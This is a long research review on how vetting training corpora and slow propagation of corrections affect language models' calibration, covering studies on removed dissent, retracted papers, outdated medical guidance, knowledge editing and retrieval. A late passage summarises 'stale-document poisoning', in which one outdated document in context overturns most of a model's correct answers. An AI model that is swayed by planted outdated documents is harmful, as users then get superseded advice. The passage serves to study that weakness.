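*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models can follow evidence that conflicts with what they have learned. The models received 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of a world with different physics. In one world, force depends on an object's speed instead of its acceleration. Each model had to work out the rules, state them precisely, use them to predict new situations and check its own work for mistakes.

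Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together passed 6 of 15 trials in that world, 6 of 15 in a world based on Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in the most complicated world. In the most complicated world, they almost always predicted the right direction of change but often got the amount wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. When a trial contained an error, the model missed it at least two-thirds of the time when reviewing its own work. Stronger models have appeared since. Still, if a model learned a false rule from an authority's corpus as thoroughly as models learn standard physics from real corpora, it might revert to that rule even with good contrary evidence in the prompt.

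Recent mathematics makes it hard to argue that models only rearrange what they have read. In July 2026 OpenAI's models settled a long-standing problem by proving that "non-sofic" groups exist. Thom (2026), in *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, writes that his earlier work with Gábor Kun was decisive in a crucial step. He had hoped the underlying theory would have major applications but had not found the right setting for it. The proof drew on human work, as most proofs do, but applied it in a way Thom had not found.

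This result is evidence against the broad claim that models cannot produce important new ideas. It is weaker evidence against Zahavy's narrower claim about new physical theories, because mathematicians had already posed the question and could recognise a correct answer. Zhang similarly distinguishes solving a precisely stated problem from building a theory from raw observations. Seeing past an institutional error can also be harder because the model may not have been told that there is a problem to solve.

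### Claims that no one can check quickly

A model can correct a respected proof without first persuading its author, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a valid step and a computer can test millions of steps at little expense. Experiments can also show that a claim is false, whatever the authorities think, but they take time and money. In 2005 a model might have identified the low rate of peanut allergy in Israel as a sign that the official advice was wrong, but it could not have confirmed this because nobody had run a trial.

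Contested questions in history and policy offer no comparable test. Economists can't rerun a year to see what would have happened without a minimum wage increase, and the evidence that would settle where the COVID-19 virus came from may no longer exist. A model can compare the documents it has, notice contradictions and point out weak arguments. But if an authority chose those documents, their agreement may reflect that choice rather than their accuracy. Raters trying to reward better answers to these questions would largely reward the ones they already agreed with.

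A model can check parts of some disputed questions. Combining the two early studies of infant sleeping position required only routine statistics, so a capable model could have done it if both studies had been in its corpus and somebody had asked.

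## What removing dissent does to a model's confidence

A model that can't work out the right answer could still express uncertainty. Removing dissent from its corpus makes this harder, because dissenting text is its main evidence that informed people disagree. The model can then become overconfident even when the vetting authority has picked the likelier answer.

### How vetting changes the share of agreement

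Suppose that a share *p* of the statements about a claim affirm it and the rest deny it. A vetting body keeps every affirming statement and removes a fraction *f* of the denials. The remaining denials amount to (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*), so the affirming share of what is left becomes:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

Removing a fraction *f* of the dissent multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 1/(1 − *f*). Removing 90 per cent therefore multiplies the odds by ten, whether the evidence for the claim is strong or weak. If the vetting body removed the same fraction of text on both sides, the odds would not change.

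We assume for now that a model's confidence in a claim equals the affirming share. We can then use the Brier score to measure whether vetting has made that confidence better or worse. The score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. A model that is 70 per cent confident in a claim scores 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false. If a share *q* of claims of some kind are true and the model has confidence *c* in each, its expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*c* − *q*)². The first term is uncertainty that the model can't avoid, and the second is the penalty for poor calibration.

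Removing dissent can make a model overconfident, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 70 per cent of experts accept a claim, the raw text has the same split, and majorities of this size are right 70 per cent of the time. Removing 90 per cent of the dissent raises the affirming share of the text to 0.7/0.73, or 95.9 per cent. If the model's confidence matches that share, its expected Brier score, where lower is better, worsens from 0.21 to about 0.28. A model that answered "50 per cent" to everything would do better, with a score of 0.25. A test of accuracy would miss the damage because the model still favours the same answer.

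In the second illustration, 97 per cent of experts accept the claim and are right 97 per cent of the time, but only 60 per cent of web text affirms it because of a popular myth. Removing 95 per cent of the dissent raises the affirming share to 0.6/0.62, or 96.8 per cent. This almost exactly restores calibration and improves the score from 0.166 to 0.029.

| Dissent removed | Contested claim: affirming share | Expected Brier score | Popular myth: affirming share | Expected Brier score |
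|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 0.210 | 60.0% | 0.166 |
| 50% | 82.4% | 0.225 | 75.0% | 0.078 |
| 90% | 95.9% | 0.277 | 93.8% | 0.030 |
| 95% | 97.9% | 0.288 | 96.8% | 0.029 |
| All | 100% | 0.300 | 100% | 0.030 |

Vetting improves a model's calibration when dissent is more common in the raw text than among informed people, and harms it when dissent is equally common in both. The claim that vaccines cause autism is probably an example of the first case, and the dispute among economists about the minimum wage may be an example of the second. A vetting body that excluded whatever contradicted its guidelines would treat both alike. To get both right, it would have to know how informed opinion divides on each question and remove a different amount of text for each.

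The first illustration depends on how often expert majorities are right. If 70 per cent majorities were right nine times in ten, removing 90 per cent of the dissent would improve the score from 0.13 to 0.09, because the original text would have understated how likely the claim was to be true. The reversal rates for heart guidelines are only a rough guide to how often majorities are right, since they don't reflect how divided the experts were.

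The Brier score also penalises extreme confidence only lightly. In the table, removing the last of the dissent about the popular myth worsens the score by only 0.001. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would be infinite if a model gave a claim 100 per cent and it proved false. This stricter rule may be the better guide for a medical adviser, which can do great harm when it is certain and wrong. The first illustration also looks worse under the logarithmic score, because the expected score rises from 0.88 to 1.42 bits, compared with 1 bit for always answering "50 per cent".

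### Whether confidence follows the text

There is good theoretical reason to expect a model's confidence to follow its training text, at least before post-training. Pretraining minimises the logarithmic score on the next token, which penalises a model for giving it too much or too little probability. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend this reasoning to whole answers. If a model were 70 per cent confident on questions it got right only 60 per cent of the time, training could reduce its loss by lowering that confidence. They argue that pretraining should already make such easy improvements.

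To test this, they asked each model the same question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and used the most common answer's share as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones.

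The training loss measures how well a model predicts its training text, not whether that text is true. This hardly matters for trivia such as capital cities, because most of what people write about them is true. But if an authority had removed the dissent on a contested claim, training would match the model's confidence to the vetted text. The model would then be well calibrated about what the authority says, but overconfident that the authority is right.

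Experiments that vary the training text directly partly support the formula. When one consistent false rule supplied 60 per cent of the solutions in Krestnikov's small mathematical corpora, the models rated the false solution likelier than the correct one in 72 per cent of pairs, rising to 90 per cent of pairs when the rule supplied 80 per cent of the solutions. Scattered errors again had less effect. When only one solution in five was correct and the four wrong ones were random, a model still gave the correct one 36 per cent of the probability. The formula may therefore exaggerate the effect of removing critics who disagree with one another. It should be more accurate when the critics share one counterclaim, such as that a drug does nothing.

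Real language models respond less evenly. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued pretraining models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 simple facts, replacing some with falsehoods such as that the tiger is the fastest animal. When 10 per cent of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. This rose to between 27 and 33 per cent when half the statements were false, and to more than 55 per cent when at least 90 per cent were. The models had already learned the correct facts in their original training, which probably explains why they gave the false answer less than half the time when half the statements were false. Individual answers also tended to stay stable for a long time and then flip suddenly.

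Hedging did not increase as the text became more conflicted. Unclear answers stayed at roughly 25 to 35 per cent, and that category included badly formatted replies as well as indecisive ones. Keeping dissent in a corpus may therefore make a model's answers vary between attempts without adding any statement that the question is disputed. A user who asks only once would see no sign of the disagreement.

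### Political content in training data

Political questions let researchers compare real corpora with the models trained on them. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled six datasets used to train three openly documented model families. They used language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and to record its position on eight policy issues such as migration and environmental protection. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratios ranged from 1.7 to 2.6 to one in the pretraining data and were 4.5 and 6.3 to one in the post-training data, although a smaller share of the post-training documents was political.

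The researchers then measured the models' own positions using 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each in 72 versions. Across the eight issues, a dataset's positions and those of the model trained on it had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern. OLMo already showed this relationship before post-training, with a correlation of 0.92 for its main pretraining corpus. Law and order was the issue on which most datasets leaned least, and most models had only a weak position on it.

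This fits the assumption that models follow their text, but it doesn't confirm the formula. Each correlation is based on eight issues, so the margins of error are wide, and one model family's correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant. A model that doubled every lean in its corpus would also produce a high correlation, although it would be far more one-sided than the text. Ceron and colleagues say their results show an association and do not establish that changing the data would change the model by a similar amount. It is also impossible to compute a Brier score for a statement such as "childcare should be free", because no outcome would settle it.

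The four pretraining datasets had very similar patterns of political positions (average correlation 0.96), although their developers had filtered them differently. Filtering changed the strength of some positions but not their direction. We can therefore infer little from existing quality filters about what would happen if an authority removed one side of an argument.

The share of text that takes one side of a question can also differ from the share of people who do. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) studied 32 US Supreme Court cases, for each of which at least 1,500 Americans had given their views. The outputs of two versions of OLMo correlated with the documents in their training corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63, but not significantly with public opinion. Most of the other models didn't match public opinion either, though one large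 Llama model was about as close to Democratic voters as to its probable training data. The survey covered ordinary citizens rather than legal experts, so we can't tell from it whether the training text was better or worse informed than the public.

### What post-training does to confidence

Most people use models that have been through post-training, which often makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to how likely it is to be right. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model. The original and a version trained further on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained on preferences between pairs of answers was badly miscalibrated. One likely cause, cited in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), is that the reward models that score answers during post-training often rate confident answers higher, whether or not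 they are correct.

Most benchmarks add to the problem by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. Training on problems with checkable answers can also worsen calibration. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), such training improved a model's mathematical reasoning but increased one measure of its calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362.

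Post-training can also repair overconfidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that further training on example answers restored calibration in a model that reinforcement learning had made overconfident, leaving an average gap of 3.4 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The method needs examples that trainers know to be correct, which are easy to find for arithmetic and trivia. For a contested medical claim, trainers might have only the authority's answer. Training on that answer would teach the model to predict the authority's verdict, so the model would still be overconfident whenever the authority was more certain than the evidence justified.

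In finished products, these effects could hide much of the difference between vetted and open text. A model trained on the open corpus in the first illustration might start at 70 per cent and reach 95 per cent after post-training, close to where the vetted model began. To measure the effect of vetting, researchers would have to test the models both before and after post-training.

### How models handle scientific uncertainty

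The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, attaches a confidence level to many of its findings. In *ClimateX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 of these statements, hid the labels, and asked three models to rate a test set of 300 as low, medium, high or very high confidence. GPT-4 scored highest, with 47 per cent correct when given four examples. Three people without climate expertise got about 36 per cent right, and guessing would give 25 per cent. All three models overestimated the experts' confidence in the low and medium statements, and none answered "I don't know" to more than 4 per cent. The prompt called the model "knowledgeable", which may have made that answer less likely.

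Two years later, models without web search had barely improved. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 48.7 per cent of the statements correctly. Letting a smaller Gemini model reason for longer made it more overconfident. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 89.3 per cent, which Lacombe and colleagues attribute to better access to evidence. But the statements come from public reports that print the confidence level at the end of each sentence, so the model may often have found the correct label online.

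Labels like the IPCC's may offer a way to vet text without removing all signs of doubt. A corpus of the panel's reports could exclude outside critics and still show a model which findings the panel considers weak. A small model with 355 million parameters, trained on the other labelled statements, got 53.7 per cent right, better than Gemini without search. Explicit labels seem to help somewhat, but they can record only the doubts the authority admits. For example, a label added when the World Health Organization posted its "fact check" about airborne spread would probably have made matters worse.

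The best answer to many medical questions is that nobody knows yet. *MedREQAL* (Vladika, Schneider and Matthes, 2024) turned 2,786 systematic reviews by Cochrane, a charity that assesses medical evidence, into questions about whether a treatment works. Models had to answer them from memory. For 2,057 of the questions, or 74 per cent, the review had found too little evidence to say.

| Source of the answers | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Accuracy |
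|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane reviews | 543 | 186 | 2,057 | – |
| Mixtral | 753 | 3 | 2,030 | 62.0% |
| GPT-4 | 1,835 | 5 | 946 | 41.3% |
| PMC-LLaMA | 1,417 | 682 | 687 | 32.4% |
| ChatDoctor | 2,046 | 200 | 103 | 22.1% |

GPT-4 classified the evidence as supporting the treatment more than three times as often as the reviews did. A program that always answered "not enough evidence" would have beaten every model in the table. GPT-3.5 assigned the reference labels from the reviews' conclusions. A check of 100 labels found 92 per cent correct, so labelling mistakes can't account for errors on this scale.

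The two medical models in the table are the most relevant to vetting. PMC-LLaMA had extra training on biomedical research articles, and ChatDoctor on conversations between patients and doctors, yet both were less cautious than the general-purpose models. Journals' preference for positive results and doctors' habit of recommending something could both teach a model to say yes. But the medical models were built on older and weaker systems, so their training text may not explain the difference. A third medical model, MedAlpaca, chose "not enough evidence" 1,733 times and beat GPT-4.

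*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether 22 open models could grade the evidence behind medical claims on a four-level scale. The models' stated grades were no better than chance. A simple statistical program using the models' internal activity did better, with a median score of 71.8 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. But the program relied largely on wording and didn't carry over to other topics or grading systems. It may have learned little more than how weak studies tend to be phrased, so its score doesn't establish that the models contain an accurate sense of evidence that they fail to express.

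### Overconfidence that has other causes

Models can also overstate a finding when the original text, with all its qualifications, is in front of them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They looked for three changes that broaden a claim:

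- dropping a quantity, so that a result about some patients becomes one about patients in general
- changing the past tense to the present
- turning a finding into a recommendation.

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and a Llama model broadened the conclusions in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in experts' summaries of the same articles. The three Claude models tested did best, and none differed significantly from the original abstracts. Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions slightly more common overall. Some of the broader claims may have been true, since Peters and Chin-Yee checked them only against the source.

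These models left out the authors' own caveats even though they were in the prompt, so the absence of critics can't have caused the omission. For the same reason, putting dissent back into a corpus wouldn't guarantee cautious answers.

A model's confidence may also depend on which parts of a paper enter its training corpus. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an OpenAI model rate how strongly papers in eight journals claimed their main result. In six of the journals, including those on healthcare and chemistry, the claims were weakest in the discussion section and stronger in the abstract. The two exceptions covered the humanities and social sciences. All the journals came from one publisher, and only one model did the rating. Still, a vetting body that excluded no dissenting papers but could afford to license only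 abstracts might raise a model's confidence.

### The experiment nobody has run

No experiment has isolated vetting as a cause of overconfidence. Churina and colleagues varied the share of false text, but only about undisputed facts. Waight and colleagues added state-written articles and measured how favourable the answers became, not how certain. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) removed discussion of AI from pretraining text, which is closer to what a vetting body would do. It found that removal added little to the benefit of including positive documents about AI, but it tested for misaligned behaviour, not miscalibration. The formula for the affirming share is simple arithmetic, but nobody has measured how closely a large model's confidence would follow it.

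A direct test would use claims that were contested at some date and later settled by evidence. Researchers could train two models from scratch on text from before that date, replacing most of the dissent in one corpus with unrelated text of the same length and style. They would then ask both models how likely each claim was and compare their Brier scores.

The claims could come from medicine, from sources such as the trials that Herrera-Perez and colleagues reviewed and Tayebi Arasteh's collection, which already includes 395 overturned practices written as short statements. Training models large enough to learn about each treatment from old text alone would be harder, since the existing old-text models recall too little.

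## How a correction reaches a trained model

When an authority corrects its guidance, models that have already learned the old version don't change. Six things have to happen before users stop getting the wrong answer:

1. Somebody detects the error.
2. The authority admits it.
3. The authority publishes a correction.
4. The people who maintain training datasets replace or mark the old text.
5. Developers train new models on the updated datasets.
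6. People stop using the old models.

If each of the six steps waits for the one before, the total delay is the sum of their delays. A single gatekeeper would probably speed up every step after the error is admitted. It keeps one master copy, so it can replace a page and require every developer to use the new version, and it may also be able to order developers to retire old models. In an open system, copies of the old text remain on thousands of websites that no single body controls.

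The same gatekeeper is likely to slow down the detection and admission of errors, because it has removed much of the text in which critics point them out and has to judge its own mistakes. A critic's paper in an open corpus can reach the next model before the authority admits anything, while every correction to a vetted corpus has to wait for that admission, which took the World Health Organization 21 months in the case of airborne COVID-19.

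Suppose a gatekeeper can update datasets and replace models three years sooner than a looser system could. If the error is a misprint that the gatekeeper admits within weeks, the correction reaches users almost three years sooner. If the error is a doctrine that the gatekeeper defends for ten years longer than the looser system would have, the correction reaches users seven years later.

Relying on a single gatekeeper can make corrections fast, but it also means one failure can stop them all. Klonick and DiResta report that Grokipedia's automated editor used to decide on suggested corrections in a median of about three minutes. The queue froze in April 2026. Wikipedia's editors also make mistakes, but every edit there is public, so outsiders would quickly notice if corrections stopped.

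### Official corrections that never reached the datasets

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for errors that authorities had already publicly admitted and corrected. The study covers three kinds of correction: European Union corrigenda, notices stating what a law should have said; error reports verified by the editors of RFCs, the documents that set technical standards for the internet; and retractions of papers by scientific journals.

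| Correction | Dataset | Number checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU law | EurlexResources, a legal dataset | 2,082 | 1,989 (95.5%) still in the wrong form |
| EU law | FineWeb-2, French and Italian web pages | 1,764 | At least 124 (7.0%) copied in the wrong form |
| Internet standards | A sample of FineWeb, English web pages | 2,321 | At least 60 (2.6%) copied in the wrong form |
| Retracted papers | peS2o, a science corpus | 38,422 | About 12,200 present, 79% of them with no mention of the retraction |

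The first row is the most relevant to vetting because EurlexResources consists of official EU documents. A corrigendum doesn't alter the original publication, and the dataset contains laws as first published. Gracia found no corrigenda in the files checked. A vetting body that approved "the official text" could easily make the same mistake, since the original and corrected versions are both official but only the corrected one applies.

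Many of these errors are serious. In a random sample of 100, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Scope is the most debatable category, and without it the number falls to 20. The French version of one directive, for example, required certain records to be kept for at least one year, when the correct period was two.

The percentages for web pages are much lower, largely because few sites quote any particular passage of a law or technical standard. Of the 124 corrected EU errors found on the web, 113 were on sites where the EU can't replace the text. The figure for internet standards depends heavily on which date marks the correction. With a stricter date, only two of the 60 errors remain.

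Retraction also doesn't always mean that a finding is false. Among the retracted papers matched to the science corpus, the notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27 per cent and plagiarism for 11 per cent. A plagiarised paper may still be accurate. Claims also continue to spread after retraction. In a separate sample of 397 retracted papers, 53 per cent were still being cited a year or more after retraction.

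### What models answer about corrected text

Gracia then asked five models 59 questions whose answers differed between the original and corrected texts, without giving them any documents to consult. In 57 per cent of the 295 answers the models gave neither version, and in only one answer a model responded that it did not know. Of the 127 answers that did give one of the versions, 57 (45 per cent) gave the original, uncorrected one. For instance, all five models answered that a safety test for plastics that touch food was optional, as in the original text, but the corrected text makes it compulsory.

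An error rate of 45 per cent is close to what guessing between the two versions would produce. The models also chose almost at random when they saw both passages side by side, picking the corrected one 53 per cent of the time. When each passage was dated and labelled as the original or the corrigendum, the four larger models chose correctly in 99 to 100 per cent of cases and the smallest in 65 per cent. This was an easy test, because the models were told in the prompt that one version came from a corrigendum. The labels were in the prompt too, so the result doesn't show what labelling the training data would achieve.

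The study doesn't establish that the wrong answers came from the datasets. Gracia predicted that a legal model trained on a collection that includes EurlexResources would prefer the wrong wording at least five percentage points more often than the general model it was built from. The legal model preferred the wrong wording in 53.0 per cent of pairs and the general model in 54.6 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

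Six of the study's checks on its own methods also failed. The first search rule for EU law passed only 24 of 30 test cases, so Gracia changed it, and the revised rule passed all 30 new ones. An attempt to measure how common the errors are on the web failed twice, so Gracia used a minimum count instead. The rule for matching retracted papers failed its first check but was right in 145 of 150 later cases. One AI model, Claude, made all the readings and judgements, and a law student reviewed only the examples. Gracia registered the plans in advance and reported these failures.

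Gracia also has a commercial interest in the subject as a co-founder of Loxyn, which develops the measuring tool used in the study and sells knowledge tools to businesses. The central finding is still credible, because anyone can compare the published passages with the dataset. The evidence about its effect on models is much weaker.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested more directly whether corrections reach models by giving three downloadable models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention online. The models could not search the web, but journals had retracted every article at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS wrongly classified 82 per cent of the articles as not retracted, Google's Gemma 3 84 per cent and DeepSeek R1 88 per cent. The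 models would presumably have missed a larger share of retractions among lesser-known papers.

Given the full text of articles from ordinary journals, the models wrongly reported a retraction in only about 0.1 per cent of their clear answers. They were much better at recognising retractions when the correction was part of the document. Three articles in the comparison set had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models recognised the retraction in eight of nine attempts. A dataset is more likely to omit a notice published on a separate page, and a model trained on that dataset is then more likely to miss the correction.

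Models can't yet make up for missing notices by judging papers on their own. Thelwall prompted the three models to judge whether published articles contained clear errors in their methods, and the output was yes for 58 to 100 per cent of the articles, depending on the model and journal. Many of the supposed errors that were checked were minor or not errors at all.

### Medical advice that changed

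In medicine, new evidence often changes the right answer without anyone having made a mistake. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collected Cochrane's reviews of medical evidence from 2000 to early 2024. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 questions more than once, and the verdict changed for 512 of them, or one in three. In 2011, for example, there was too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 a new review had found a probable small benefit.

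The researchers asked eight models to give each of the 512 questions a verdict of "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". They scored the answers against both the old verdicts and the latest ones. The scores in the table run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed and wrong verdicts.

| Model | Score against old verdicts | Score against latest verdicts | Answers giving the old verdict |
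|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |

Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts better than the latest ones, some only barely. Most of the latest verdicts dated from before 2023, so the models could have learned them. But a program that guessed among the three choices would match the old verdict a third of the time, so the match rates are only weak evidence that models remember outdated reviews. Some of the models' written explanations are better evidence, because they cited reviews many years old.

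Vladika and colleagues suspect that old reviews have an advantage because they appear more often in training data. They searched Dolma, the open corpus used to train OLMo, for every review's title and found that older titles generally appeared more often because they had had more time to spread across the web. But OLMo was one of the two models that favoured the latest verdicts, so frequency can't be the whole explanation.

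Newer models did considerably better on a different test. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built 721 multiple-choice questions from differences between successive versions of medical guidelines. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71 per cent of the time and the outdated one 15 per cent. For Llama 3.1, a much smaller model, the figures were 55 and 25 per cent.

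The two tests are hard to compare. Guan and colleagues' questions gave the year of the guideline, which may have helped, and offered two definite recommendations. Many of the Cochrane questions required a model to recognise that the evidence was insufficient, which had also been difficult for models in the earlier Cochrane test.

Guan and colleagues also found that accuracy declined gradually as guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the date when a model's training data ended. Newer guidelines may have appeared less often in the training text. The models also often failed to identify when advice had changed. When the researchers asked for the recommendation in an older guideline, the models were 25 to 54 per cent as accurate as when asked for the current one. In a separate test that repeated the same questions for every year from 2000 to 2026, GPT-5 switched from the old advice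 to the new at the right point in fewer than 4 per cent of cases.

### How long old text outweighs new

Simple arithmetic shows why publishing a correction may do little at first. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 documents that repeat an error. After the correction, nobody writes any more of them, and 100 correct documents appear each year. After *t* years, the correct share is:

100*t* / (1,000 + 100*t*)

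The two versions are equally common after ten years, but the correct version would take 90 years to make up 90 per cent of the text. The table compares this with what happens if the dataset's maintainers remove 90 per cent of the old documents at the start, and if people keep producing 50 new copies of the error each year.

| Years after the correction | Old documents kept | 90% of old documents removed | Old documents kept and 50 copies added each year |
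|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 83% | 29% |
| 10 | 50% | 91% | 40% |
| 20 | 67% | 95% | 50% |

Removing all the old documents would bring the correct share to 100 per cent as soon as the first correct document appeared. If developers instead counted each correct document five times in training, the correct documents would reach equal weight with the old ones in two years rather than ten. Labelling the old documents as superseded would leave the shares unchanged. It might help a model tell the versions apart, but labels in pretraining have only partly stopped models from absorbing false statements.

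The calculation assumes that a model simply counts documents, which is only roughly true. The order of training may also matter. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts during pretraining and found that the model learned the largest share of them in the last 20,000 training steps. A developer might therefore get more from corrected text by saving it until late in training.

A model can also learn the new fact and still give the old one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new prime minister or head coach. When asked who held the post, four models rated the former holder as more likely than the successor in 53 to 54 per cent of cases. Even where a model could produce the newer name when the question included a date, it favoured the older name without the date in 4 to 10 per cent of cases. Putting a phrase such as "As of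 2024" before the question brought out the newer name in 61 to 81 per cent of these conflicts. This fix is simple, but it works only if the training text included the correction.

### Retraining

Training a new model from scratch on a corrected corpus is the most thorough remedy, because the error never enters the new model. But it is expensive, and it achieves little if the dataset still contains the old version, as EurlexResources does. A company can switch off an old model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded.

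Developers can instead train an existing model a little further on the corrected fact, which is much cheaper. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, tested the side effects on four models. They taught each model a changed fact, such as that the capital of France is Lyon, then asked it about other facts that shared a person, place or thing with it, directly or through a chain of up to five links. The models had answered all these questions correctly before the training but got about 36 per cent of them wrong afterwards.

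Facts about widely mentioned things were the most likely to change, and updating such facts generally did more damage elsewhere. A health authority's best-known recommendations might therefore be among the riskiest to correct this way. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, though, because its updates were false and clashed with everything else the models had learned about France, whereas a true correction might fit better. Zhang and colleagues also reduced the damage by training the models to keep their original answers to a small set of questions about popular facts.

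### Editing or removing a single claim

Knowledge editing tries to correct one fact by changing only a small part of a model's parameters. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why this can damage unrelated abilities. Inside a model, some patterns of activity are strong and others extremely weak. An edit's effect on a pattern depends on the size of the disturbance relative to the pattern's usual size. A disturbance of 0.1 changes a pattern of size 10 by 1 per cent, but it is ten times as large as a pattern of size 0.01. Later layers can then pass the distortion on.

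In one set of experiments, editing methods consistently harmed the models' core abilities, and a simple retrieval system did better in every condition tested. Editing does not slow down answers and often works well for a single isolated fact, but an authority that corrected thousands of claims over the years would need a method that works at that scale.

Standard tests can miss the damage that edits do to a model. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to a small Qwen model using a cautious method. The model's score on a general exam stayed at 62.75 per cent. But when it received a correct, an outdated and a misleading document together, its accuracy on facts the edits had not touched fell from 59 to 47 per cent. Every question in this test came with conflicting documents, so the drop would probably be smaller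 in ordinary use.

Anand also found that after 1,000 edits, three of five combinations of model and editing method fell to the level of guessing on the general examination, even though all three used published settings. All three still gave the new answer for every edited fact, so an authority that checked only whether its corrections had worked would have approved them.

Some claims, such as the result of a fraudulent experiment, have no replacement, so the aim is to make the model forget them. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, using claims from papers in computer science and medicine, and from 91 retracted papers. They wrote several questions about each claim and split the questions into two sets. They trained a model to forget the answers in one set, then used the other set to check whether it had forgotten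 the claim itself.

One unlearning method lowered OLMo's score on the retracted-paper questions used in training from 88 to 45 per cent, but its score on the other questions fell only from 85 to 78 per cent. The model had largely learned to stop answering particular questions rather than forgotten the claims behind them. Another method made a Llama model do badly on both sets, but also lowered its score on a general examination from 65 to 51 per cent. Better results may be possible, because the researchers tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and did not try methods that target a model's internal representation of a claim.

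### Looking up the current version

Retrieval is the quickest way to deliver a correction once the authority has published one, because the model itself does not have to change. If a health ministry replaced a guideline in the morning, a system that looked it up could give the new advice the same afternoon.

Giving models search results has produced real but uneven gains in accuracy. When Vladika and colleagues gave five models the top search result from PubMed, a database of medical research, their scores against the latest verdicts rose by 3 to 16 points. Qwen, the weakest model, gained the most. Guan and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to medical search tools and found that accuracy changed by −3 to +6 percentage points on current guidelines and rose by 2 to 14 points on older ones. In one failure they traced, the system found the right guideline, but the model still answered wrongly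 after a general web search added other documents.

An outdated document can also make a model wrong on a question it would otherwise get right. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 official reversals in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. One was the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overturn *Chevron*, a precedent that had required judges to defer to federal agencies for four decades. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly from memory and added one genuine but outdated document. In medicine, a small Llama model then answered wrongly 30 per cent of the time and a small Qwen model 37 per cent of the time. Telling the models to follow the document raised these rates to 66 and 75 per cent. In a further stress test, a single outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers.

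The models followed current documents in 97 to 100 per cent of trials, so they trusted almost any document, whether or not it still applied. Ahmed and colleagues tried giving them the dates of the old document and the question, but this made little difference. Stating when the old advice stopped applying worked far better. The largest Qwen model then switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases, and the largest Llama model did so in 47 to 50, depending on the format. Gracia's labels worked for a similar reason, since they showed which text was the correction.

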